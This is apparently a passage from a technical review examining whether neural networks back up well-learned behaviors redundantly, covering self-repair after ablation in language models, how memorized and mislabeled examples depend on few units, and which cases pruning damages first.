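The other main cause was reduced erasure, which Rushing and Nanda traced to small groups of neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final layer often compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the strongest compensating neuron typically lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. Different neurons did this on different tokens, and none was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, so these small groups are only part of the explanation.

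They also mention that two kinds of head don't seem to benefit from self-repair. Previous-token heads carry information from one token to the next, and induction heads continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Language models rely on both in all sorts of text, so if the hypothesis is right, both should have plenty of backup. But the observation is anecdotal, and it may be an artifact of how self-repair was measured. Previous-token heads work largely by supplying information to later heads, which a measure of direct effects misses.

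### The counterweight account

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation: some later components constantly push against what an earlier component writes, even before any ablation. Ablating the earlier component leaves them with less to push against, so they push less. On this account, the model hasn't brought in a spare pathway, because these components are still doing what they did before.

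A single ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened a signal to varying degrees. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that strongly supported the correct answer, then set the core to different values and measured how later components responded.

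They express each value as a dose, $\lambda$. If $m$ is the midpoint between a core neuron's normal activity on the two partner statements, and $\Delta$ is its activity on the partner minus its activity on the current statement, then setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values for the true and false statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that $m = 4$ and, for the true statement, $\Delta = -4$. Setting the neuron to its average of 4 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which removes the signal and also pushes the model toward "false" harder than a real false statement would.

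Ordinary ablation methods therefore give different prompts different doses, which may explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda found. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9.

To measure what a later component $r$ contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activity with the value it would take on the partner statement, and recorded how much the correct verdict's lead shrank. A positive contribution, $E_r$, means that the component supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

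$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The first term, $\text{own}_r$, is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. The slope, $\gamma_r$, measures how the contribution depends on the core. A component is a "relay" if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a "counterweight" if its slope is negative.

For one counterweight in Mistral, both $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ were about −0.4. It therefore contributed −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 when the core's signal was removed, and about 0 when the signal was reversed. Removing the signal reduced this neuron's effect against the correct verdict by 0.4 points but did not eliminate it.

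The core could influence 81 of the later components that Ahmad and colleagues selected. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The researchers fitted the lines at three doses and tested them at two doses in between, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper where the core's output weights lined up closely with the later component's input weights. This suggests that the couplings are part of the trained model, not a product of the intervention.

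The count of 68 is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it seems, because the criterion was only that the slope differed from zero. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the intermediate ones more accurately than a straight line, although the curvature was small. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the results can't show how common counterweights are in a model as a whole.

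They repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the line, this time under a criterion that also limited curvature, and all seven had negative slopes. Two others had slopes close to zero. The last, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled head 10.7. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. This head normally pushes toward the wrong name, so much of what looks like self-repair in the circuit may come from it pushing less.

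### Telling a backup from a released brake

A negative slope, however, doesn't show that a component was opposing the right answer. It shows only that the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a backup would do the same. Consider two invented components with the same slope:

| Component | Core intact (+1) | Core signal removed (0) | Core signal reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
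| Brake: $-0.4 - 0.4\lambda$ | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Backup: $0.4 - 0.4\lambda$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The brake and the backup would both count as counterweights, since each one's contribution to the right answer's score rises by 0.4 points when the core's signal disappears. But the brake's contribution is still negative, while the backup, which did nothing in the intact model, now supports the right answer using information from elsewhere. The backup's response is also gradual, so a straight-line response can't rule out a spare pathway.

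A component's contribution at dose 0 is useful for telling whether it is a spare pathway. At negative doses, the core pushes toward the wrong answer, so any component that opposes the core helps the right answer, even if it has no information of its own. Ahmad and colleagues give the fitted line for one prominent counterweight neuron in each of the four models. All four neurons still opposed the correct verdict at dose 0, so they work against the core rather than acting as spare pathways.

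The IOI heads, by contrast, seem to include real backups. One of the seven with negative slopes is head 10.0, a name mover that normally copies the right name to the output. In ablations by Gong and colleagues, removing the eight labeled backups lowered the margin by 0.30 in the intact model, and by 1.02 when the three name movers had already been removed. If the eight had only been brakes, removing them should have helped the right name or made no difference.

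Rushing and Nanda add evidence that the backup heads can copy names as the name movers do. The backup heads began to copy names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda also observed backup heads copying names in ordinary text. The IOI circuit therefore seems to contain both heads that partly take over from the name movers and at least one head that pushes less toward the wrong name when the name movers are missing.

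Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is nearly inactive in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. An experiment could separate the two accounts by lowering the core's dose from +1 to 0 in steps, removing one later component at each step, and measuring the effect on the right answer. As the core's signal fades, removing a backup should do more harm, while removing a brake should help less.

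CoAx ignores the direction of the changes it measures, so a head that scores highly would still need a test of this kind.

If late layers push down strongly supported answers more than weakly supported ones, as the erasure in Chinchilla suggests, well-learned behaviors would show more self-repair without having more pathways. Total self-repair is therefore a poor measure of redundancy, and using it could create a false link between redundancy and learning.

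### A verdict that depends heavily on one or two neurons

The true/false experiment also shows how unevenly a model can spread a behavior it performs correctly. Ahmad and colleagues used only statement pairs that the model judged correctly. They then set the core, which in Llama was a single neuron, to the value for the opposite answer. The correct verdict's average lead fell by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model.

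These percentages come from reversing the core's signal, and removing it would do less damage. If the effect is linear, removal would reduce the lead by about half as much, or roughly 26% to 28% of the lead. That is still a lot for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands, and it is evidence against any version of the hypothesis that requires a well-learned behavior to be spread evenly over many components.

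When the core was reversed to push toward the wrong answer, the correct verdict still stayed ahead on average, though its lead in Llama fell from 3.9 points to about 1.8. The rest of the model supplied enough support to outweigh the reversed core, so the result doesn't show that the behavior is brittle. We don't know whether that support comes from a few complete pathways or from many small contributions. A behavior can therefore rely heavily on one neuron and still survive losing it, so concentration and redundancy need to be measured separately.

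### Two circuits for the same task

In the experiments so far, researchers damaged a model and then looked for what compensated. Chen and colleagues instead searched the intact GPT-2 small for two separate IOI circuits. As described earlier, each circuit scored 100% alone, and the two shared only 96 of their 2,351 connections (4.1%).

The circuits overlap much more in their components than in their connections. About 64% of the components that appear in either circuit appear in both, so ablating a component would often damage both circuits. The overlap in connections is low partly because the search penalizes reusing them. Without that penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that shared 18.5% of their connections. Still, the searches did not all have to find the same set of connections. The circuits from 20 searches with the penalty had only 11 connections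 in common.

If the second circuit had been an independent backup, the model should have kept working without the first, but accuracy fell to about 46%. The search favored circuits with this property, but that preference doesn't explain why the circuits have it.

One possible explanation is that the second circuit needs some of the 96 shared connections. Another is interference from parts of the model that push the output toward the wrong name. The 100% score comes from running a circuit with everything else switched off, including those parts. When they are active, they may outweigh the second circuit's push toward the right name. Running the second circuit alone, without the shared connections, would help separate these explanations. If it still scored 100%, interference would be the more likely cause.

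In the same study, Chen and colleagues found that a much smaller circuit reached 86.7% accuracy alone. It has three connections, which run from the input through the first block of neurons and head 10.7 to the output. In the intact model, head 10.7 pushes the output away from the right name. In the isolated circuit, it probably suppresses the repeated name instead, which makes the right name the more likely answer. A circuit's success in isolation therefore doesn't show that the intact model uses it to produce the behavior.

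In the full model, removing any one of these three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. The three are consecutive links in one chain, although connections that back one another up would produce the same pattern. A simple chain would have failed after losing one link, so other connections must be interacting with these three in ways that the accuracy figures don't show.

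Some of this multiplicity may not come from training. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections in this analysis, so there are astronomically many possible circuits of about 1,200 connections. Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that because there are more possible circuits than distinguishable effects on the scores, some circuits must produce nearly identical outputs. Two circuits give the same answer if their scores for each possible answer differ by less than half the margin. A larger margin lets more circuits qualify, so by this argument confident behaviors would have more circuits even if training had built no extra pathways for them.

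A control with random weights would help. Chen and colleagues' searches in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M all used trained models, so they don't show how many circuits the same method would find in an untrained network of the same size. Researchers have found working subnetworks even in random networks, so that number may not be zero. Until someone measures it, the two IOI circuits show that several subsets of a trained model can do the task, but not that learning the task created them.

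### A search that found no compact backup

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports a more direct search for a backup, which found none. The researchers gave each model pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They then measured whether the model favored nouns for people or for inanimate things, averaging over several hundred nouns of each kind.

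In all four models, the researchers found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. After they deleted it, the best replacement recovered less than 0.05%. When they deleted just the 20 most important connections, replacements still recovered only 1.6% to 5.6%. Removing other groups of 20 high-ranking connections left at least 58% of the difference, so the loss wasn't just due to the number of connections removed.

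The missing backup would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if the models had been good at the task. They got both sentences of a pair right only 45% to 50% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and the researchers searched for circuits using only pairs that the model got right. By accuracy, at least, animacy in this test isn't a well-learned behavior.

The first deletion may have removed the backups along with the main pathway. The search kept connections that brought the behavior back when restored, so a circuit can include two pathways that are each sufficient for the behavior. The circuits were large enough to make this plausible, containing 7% to 13% of all connections in three of the models and 1.74% in Qwen.

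Deleting only 20 connections mostly avoids that problem, but one of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first block of neurons, and cutting it would disable any pathways that begin there. Given the search results, a compact backup that is separate from the first step is unlikely, but there could still be several pathways that share that step and divide later.

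## Do memorized examples depend on fewer units than typical ones?

Researchers can use mislabeled training data to compare behaviors that a network performs equally well but has learned differently. If someone relabels a photo of a frog as "truck", nothing in the other photos supports that label, so a network that outputs it must have memorized the photo. A network that fits all its training data gives the label "truck" to this photo as reliably as to photos of real trucks. If redundancy tracks generalization, disabling fewer units should be enough to change its answer for the frog than for a real truck.

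### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, first compared whole networks. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and the large photo collection ImageNet, shuffling a different fraction of the labels each time. They then set units to zero in random order, where a unit is a single neuron or, in networks that scan an image with filters, a channel (one filter's output across the whole image). Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy on their own training images sooner than networks trained on true labels, though more shuffling didn't always make accuracy fall sooner.

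The hypothesis predicts this result, but Morcos and colleagues explain it without assuming spare pathways. In their account, a network that memorizes has more to store, so it should use more of its units, and removing units at random is more likely to remove one that matters. A network trained on true labels tolerates the removals better because more of its units are idle. This implies that memorization uses more units in total, even if each memorized label depends on only a few.

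The effect also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on correctly labeled CIFAR-10, and the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. They had varied the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, to get a spread of results, so it may have affected both robustness and generalization. In another set of 192 networks with 96 combinations of training settings, the rank correlation between robustness to ablation and accuracy on new images was 0.914. When they drew 48 settings at random, selecting by robustness alone found one of the five best 83% of the time. These comparisons are all between networks, so they don't show whether a single network supports its better-learned behaviors more redundantly.

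Dropout can apparently make memorized labels robust to the loss of units too. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers while switching off a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the units at each step. Removing up to that fraction after training barely reduced training accuracy, whether the labels were true or shuffled. When more units were removed, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster, while those trained on true labels were about equally robust regardless of the dropout rate used in training.

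Morcos and colleagues' explanation is that a memorizing network can copy information into several units, but training rewards only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. If any one of three copies is enough, removing 20% of units at random removes all three 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$), but removing 60% removes all three 21.6% of the time ($0.6^3$). They didn't check whether their networks contained such copies. If they are right, memorized labels can have backups, and redundancy depends partly on the damage done to a network during training.

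Average accuracy can also hide a class's heavy dependence on one unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognize 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For each class, they also searched for the ten units whose removal did the most damage. Removing those ten lowered the class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units barely changed it.

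The test images were new, so these abilities generalize, yet some still depend heavily on a single unit. Random ablation would rarely reveal this, because it seldom hits the unit that a particular class depends on.

### Counting channels one image at a time

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, made the comparison inside a single network. They trained ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the images a random wrong label. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 clean images, they removed channels one at a time until the network's answer changed. At every step, the search used gradients to find the channel whose removal would most increase

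$$\ell(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell(x_k, y_k).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts a label. The first term is the loss on the image under test, and the second is the average loss on the training data, which Maini and colleagues estimated from a random batch. The search therefore favors channels whose removal raises the loss on that image but has little effect on the average loss. To keep the search from depending on tiny quirks of the image, they averaged the network's predictions over five slightly noisy versions of it. They also averaged the final counts over 30 training runs.

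Predictions for mislabeled images flipped after an average of 5.1 removals, compared with 15.7 for clean images. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than ten. Using only the number of removals to identify mislabeled images gave an AUC of 0.89. A method based on how late a network learns each image scores 0.87, and one based on how soon the network forgets it scores 0.93.

This is better evidence for the hypothesis than a comparison between networks, because the same network classifies both kinds of image and gets nearly all of them right. The critical channels were also in similar layers for both kinds, so a difference in depth doesn't explain the gap.

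### What the count measures

Examples with equal accuracy can still have different margins, though, and Maini and colleagues didn't match the margins. Mislabeled images are especially likely to have small margins, because the true label also scores high. A photo of a frog labeled "truck" still has all the features that lead the network to answer "frog" for other photos.

Experiments on arithmetic suggest that this rival survives memorization. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. The model first gave correct answers even to the problems with wrong training answers, then later memorized the wrong answers. After that, they could still read the first digit of the correct answer from a middle layer for about half of these problems. The memorized digit replaced it only near the end of the computation.

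If image classifiers behave the same way, a mislabeled image may flip after a few units are removed because the general pattern already supports another label. The number of removals needed would then depend on the strength of that pattern as well as on the support for the memorized label. Recording which label each image flips to would help test this. If most of the frogs mislabeled as trucks were classified as frogs again, competition from the correct label would probably explain part of the difference between memorized and typical examples.

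Du and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that memories need fewer components. They trained another model to answer questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and again included some wrong answers in the training data. The circuit for the answers that generalize appeared to be a subset of the circuit for the memorized ones. When they erased the mentor's name from the model's activity, the memorized answers also became less likely, even though the model could in principle have memorized them without working out who the mentor was.

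A memorized answer can have a larger circuit and still be easier to break if it needs both the general computation and a correction. Disabling a few units might be enough to remove the correction, and the extra steps would make the chain longer. At the failure rate of 0.1 per link used earlier, lengthening a chain from four links to six lowers its chance of survival from 66% to 53%. However, the correction may not be a single link, since Du and colleagues conclude that the models spread each memory over several input tokens and intermediate results.

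The search rule could also inflate the count for clean images. Suppose a mislabeled image and a clean image each have a margin just under 6 points, with three channels that contribute 2 points each and twelve that contribute 0.5 each. For the mislabeled image, no other image depends on the three large channels, so the search removes them and the answer flips after three removals. For the clean image, the large channels also support thousands of similar images, so the search may skip them and remove the twelve small ones instead. The counts are then 3 and 12, although the two images have the same margin and the same distribution of support.

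In the experiment, the search didn't fully avoid shared channels. Removing the channels it found for a clean image left accuracy on the other training images about 10 points lower than removing those it found for a mislabeled one. Typical images therefore seem to share more of their channels. But sharing doesn't imply redundancy, because a channel that a thousand images use can still be the only pathway for each of them. Repeating the search without the penalty, on images with equal margins, would show how much of the gap between 5.1 and 15.7 remains.

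### Birds on the wrong background

Correctly labeled exceptions show a similar pattern, but the comparison has the same problem of unequal margins. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can classify most pictures correctly from the background. The exceptions are small groups of pictures in which the background is misleading.

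*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai et al., 2025) zeroed up to three channels in a ResNet-50, choosing those with the largest gradients or weights. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups and by as much as 11.96 points on the minority groups.

Before the ablation, the network got about 97% of the majority training pictures right, but only 47.83% of the landbirds over water and 69.64% of the waterbirds over land. There are only two possible answers, so many minority pictures probably had small margins. The minority groups are also small. The standard training set has 56 waterbirds over land, so a change of 10.72 points in that group, one of the largest that You and colleagues report, amounts to about six pictures.

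New pictures partly test the margin explanation, since the network's confidence is just as low on them. Removing the three channels with the largest weights changed accuracy on waterbirds over land by 10.72 points on training pictures but only 0.31 points on new ones, which suggests that those channels held something specific to the training pictures. For landbirds over water, however, the same removal changed accuracy by 1.63 points on training pictures and 2.17 points on new ones.

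The network also probably didn't memorize most of the minority pictures it got right. Its accuracy on those groups was only about 12 points higher on training pictures than on new ones, so it would probably have recognized most of them without training on them. The study's results fit the hypothesis, but they are therefore weak evidence about memorized examples.

### Resetting a whole layer

Another experiment by Maini and colleagues suggests that memories are less brittle than the channel counts imply. They reset one layer of a trained network to its starting weights, froze the other layers, and retrained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose to nearly 100% at some point during retraining, even though the reset layer was not retrained on those images. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce the wrong labels.

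Maini and colleagues repeated this with atypical images, which are correctly labeled but which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. Accuracy on these images recovered no matter which layer they reset. They conclude that memories of atypical images are more spread out than memories of wrong labels.

Failure to recover is harder to interpret, because retraining can settle on a different solution. After one layer of a digit classifier was reset, accuracy on mislabeled images rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%. The peak shows that the other layers still held the information, although the final accuracy alone would have suggested that they didn't.

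The recovery doesn't establish causal redundancy, because the experiment replaced a layer with a working substitute, whereas ablation removes components without replacing them. A memory could still depend on a single pathway through the new layer if the steps specific to that memory were in other layers. But the result is evidence against the idea that every layer contributes an indispensable step specific to the memory. It's also compatible with the average of 5.1 channels, because retraining rebuilds a layer's channels, while the search leaves the channels it removes at zero.

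### Training can decide where memories sit

The training method also affects how many units a memorized example depends on. Maini and colleagues designed example-tied dropout, which keeps a fixed share of each layer's channels on for every image. Each image also gets a small set of the remaining channels, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, they switched off all the image-specific channels.

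| Dataset | Mislabeled training images | Clean training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Each arrow runs from accuracy with all channels on to accuracy with the image-specific ones off. Random guessing would match about 10% of the false labels, so accuracy far below that on those labels suggests the network was again classifying images by the general pattern. Most of the clean images it misclassified without those channels were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabeled in the original dataset. Networks of comparable sparsity, trained with ordinary dropout or with fewer weights, still matched more than 99% of the false labels, so limited capacity doesn't explain the result.

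In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) applied the idea to language models. Most neurons in their models are always on, and each training sequence also switches on its own subset of a reserved pool. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a mix of web text and repeated short stories. Deleting the pool after training closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, while performance on new stories worsened little or not at all. The remaining gap suggests that the shared neurons had also memorized part of the repeated text.

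In a simpler design that failed, Ghosal and colleagues let repeated text update only one group of neurons and all other text update only the rest. Deleting the first group still made the model worse on new text, and the damage grew as training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to the first group's presence. An ablation can therefore damage a behavior even if the removed neurons were never trained on it.

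### Images that a diffusion model copies

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in steps, guided by a text prompt, and some prompts make it copy a training image. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) studied 500 such prompts in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. They looked for neurons with unusual activity in the layers that feed the prompt into the picture. They switched these neurons off until the copying stopped, then switched back on any that didn't have to be off to prevent it.

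For exact copies, the median was 4 neurons, and a single neuron was enough for 28 of the prompts. For template copies, which reproduce a layout or an object but vary in other details, the median was 21. For a few prompts, the method identified more than 100 neurons across many layers, and switching them off still didn't stop the copying. Hintersdorf and colleagues call these prompts "highly memorized", which would suggest that stronger memories are more redundant.

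These prompts are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than their name implies. They were rare, and most of them produced template copies, which reproduce less of the original than exact copies do. The method also measures success with a similarity score that can't always separate the copied part of a picture from the rest, so some of the extra neurons may be the result of measurement error.

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that other neurons can replace the ones they switched off when the prompt is ordinary, but not when it is memorized. They base this on the finding that switching the neurons off barely changed the affected layers' outputs on ordinary prompts. But the outputs would also barely change if those neurons did little on ordinary prompts to begin with and so didn't need replacing.

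*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, gives stronger evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold each memory. It showed that other inputs can still make the model reproduce a memorized image after the neurons thought to store it are removed. A control with images the model hadn't memorized indicated that these inputs weren't simply supplying the picture. Different inputs that led to the same image also produced different patterns of activity, and searches based on those patterns selected different weights. In language models, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that removing different sets of attention heads reduces word-for-word recall, which suggests that those memories are distributed too.

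The model can produce the copied images through many pathways, but removing a few neurons usually stops it from producing them in response to their original captions, and no backup takes over. Whether the behavior counts as redundant therefore depends on whether it is defined as producing the image at all or only in response to its caption. Neuron counts like those from NeMo measure only the response to the caption, so they can make a memory look more fragile than it is.

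### Strength of storage or generalization?

Redundancy might depend on how strongly a model has stored something, whether or not what it stored generalizes. The model could then store a random label it has seen many times as redundantly as a common pattern. The dropout experiments are consistent with this, since training seemed to make the model store even meaningless labels with some redundancy. The diffusion results are evidence against it if an exact copy counts as a stronger memory than a template, because exact copies depended on fewer neurons.

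Ghosal and colleagues trained models on either 100 ordinary stories or 100 stories with random strings of tokens attached, repeating every example 128 times to hold exposure fixed. They then used two existing methods to locate and remove the neurons responsible for the memorized text. Removing memories of the ordinary stories harmed the model's general performance more than removing memories of the random strings. With one of the methods, the ordinary stories were also harder to erase.

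The number of repetitions can't explain that difference, but resemblance to the rest of the training data could. Memories of ordinary text appear to share components with the model's general ability to write stories. As with the clean images, this is evidence of sharing, but the experiment didn't test whether either kind of memory had a backup.

Repetition is also an unreliable sign of how secure a memory is. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the Pythia models' training data with those that occur five times or fewer. At successive checkpoints, they estimated how an update on other text would affect each sequence. The updates tended to overwrite the frequent sequences, which therefore had to be repeated to stay memorized, but had little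 effect on the rare ones. The researchers could also remove memorization from the final model by altering a small set of parameters that they had identified early in training.

An experiment could separate the effect of storage strength from that of generalization by showing a model some randomly labeled images once per pass through the data and others ten or a hundred times. Researchers would then compare these images with typical ones at equal margins. Instead of counting removals, they would compare the damage from removing units together with the summed damage from removing each one alone. Storage strength would be the better explanation if the most repeated random labels had as much backup as the typical images, while generalization would be the better one if those labels remained fragile despite their large margins.

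## What does pruning remove first?

Pruning permanently removes weights or components from a network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the compute needed to run it. It often has little effect on average accuracy, but rare or unusual cases tend to fail first. They may fail first because they have fewer pathways, have smaller margins, or depend on the kind of weight that pruning methods target.

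### How pruning methods choose

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that small weights have little effect. The share of weights it removes is the network's sparsity.

Gradient-informed pruning estimates how much the loss would rise without each weight. A simple score for a weight $w$ is

$$\left| w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|,$$

which multiplies the weight by the effect that a slight adjustment to it has on the loss $L$. Other scores use curvature, meaning how quickly that effect changes as the weight moves. In either case, researchers have to measure the loss on a sample of data, known as calibration data.

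Structured pruning removes whole attention heads, neurons or channels. It can use the same scores, for example by adding up the scores of all the weights in a head.

How easily pruning breaks a behavior is only indirect evidence about the pathways behind it. Researchers usually report the total damage from removing many weights but don't compare it with the sum of the damage from removing them separately, so they can't tell whether the weights back each other up or their effects just add up. Many also keep training the network during or after pruning, so it may relearn what it lost.

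A behavior that survives pruning may still have lost its backup. A silent backup like the one in the earlier example has a gradient score of zero, so gradient-informed pruning would remove it first, and the behavior would seem undamaged.

### Images that change label

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, showed how much a stable average can hide. They trained 30 image classifiers from scratch at each of four sparsity levels, removing the smallest weights gradually during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. For each test image, they found the label that each group of 30 chose most often. They counted an image as affected if the pruned and unpruned groups disagreed. They also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. These are the results for ImageNet, which has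 1,000 classes:

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen by only 4 points, but the predicted label had changed for about one test image in ten. Some classes gained relative to the average, though the losses were larger than the gains.

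The figures for 30% sparsity are close to what chance would produce. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 classes should pass the test even if pruning had no effect. Hooker and colleagues also trained a separate group of networks and rounded them to 16-bit precision without pruning them. These networks differed from the unpruned group on 2,019 images, although their accuracy was almost identical. Many of the images affected at low sparsity are therefore probably borderline cases that any new group of 30 networks might classify differently.

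The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which got only about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of a random sample. When 85 people examined 1,230 images, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required choosing between very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Networks probably have small margins on such images, so Hooker and colleagues' results fit the margin explanation at least as well as the pathway explanation.

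Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms the "long tail" of less frequent cases, but an image can be hard without being rare. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on data in which 20% of the images were atypical and another 20% had wrong labels. By the end of ordinary training, the networks' confidence was similarly low on both. When the researchers also trained on altered copies of the images, such as mirrored or cropped versions, confidence rose more on the atypical ones. A measure based on difficulty alone would group mislabeled images with atypical ones, though only the atypical ones are rare examples of something the network could learn.

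Pruning also damages text classifiers unevenly, but the damage is less connected to rarity. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, applied Hooker and colleagues' method to two kinds of language model, using eight pruning methods and sparsity levels from 20% to 99%. On the two topic-classification datasets, the affected texts came from both common and rare topics, roughly in proportion to each topic's size except for the most common ones. The affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read than other texts.

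### Rare diseases

Medical images give a clearer test of rarity because some diseases appear hundreds of times more often than others. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used chest X-rays with 20 labels and photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. The most common label in the X-ray training set appears 44,625 times and the rarest 88 times. The researchers pruned two image-classifier designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to a maximum of 95% sparsity with magnitude pruning, random pruning and two gradient-informed methods, SNIP and GraSP.

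For each class, Khalid and colleagues recorded the sparsity at which performance had fallen by at least 20%. Rarer classes generally reached that point at lower sparsity with all four methods, though there were exceptions. To explain this, they suggest that networks develop "more redundant feature representations" for common diseases and rely on fewer pathways for rare ones. This is very close to the hypothesis, but they didn't test it.

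Part of the pattern may come from the performance metric, average precision, which is high when a model ranks images with a label above images without it. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of images that have the label, which is 0.38 for "no finding" (8,015 of the 21,081 test X-rays) but only 0.003 for calcification of the aorta (55 X-rays). If the common label started at 0.6, falling to a random ranking would lose it at most 37% of its score, while a rare label starting at 0.1 could lose 97%. The same fall to a random ranking would therefore look much worse for the rare label.

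The four methods also test different things. Khalid and colleagues applied magnitude and random pruning to fully trained classifiers without retraining them, so those results show which trained behaviors survive pruning. They applied SNIP and GraSP before training the networks on the medical images, which tests what a sparse network can learn.

### Spare heads that support recall

Components that one behavior doesn't need may be essential to another. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* identified attention heads a model could lose without predicting Wikipedia text any worse. The researchers froze the model's weights and learned an on/off switch for each head, with a reward for turning heads off and a penalty for any rise in prediction error. They then tested whether the model could still recite passages from its training data. A passage counted as recalled if the model, given 32 tokens, produced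 the next 32 exactly.

The control was to remove the same number of heads at random, five times per model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity: intact / chosen heads removed / random heads removed | Passages recalled: intact / chosen heads removed / random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 | 5,540 / 473 / 330 |
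| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 | 20,000 / 2,875 / 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 | 20,000 / 3,500 / 4,751 |

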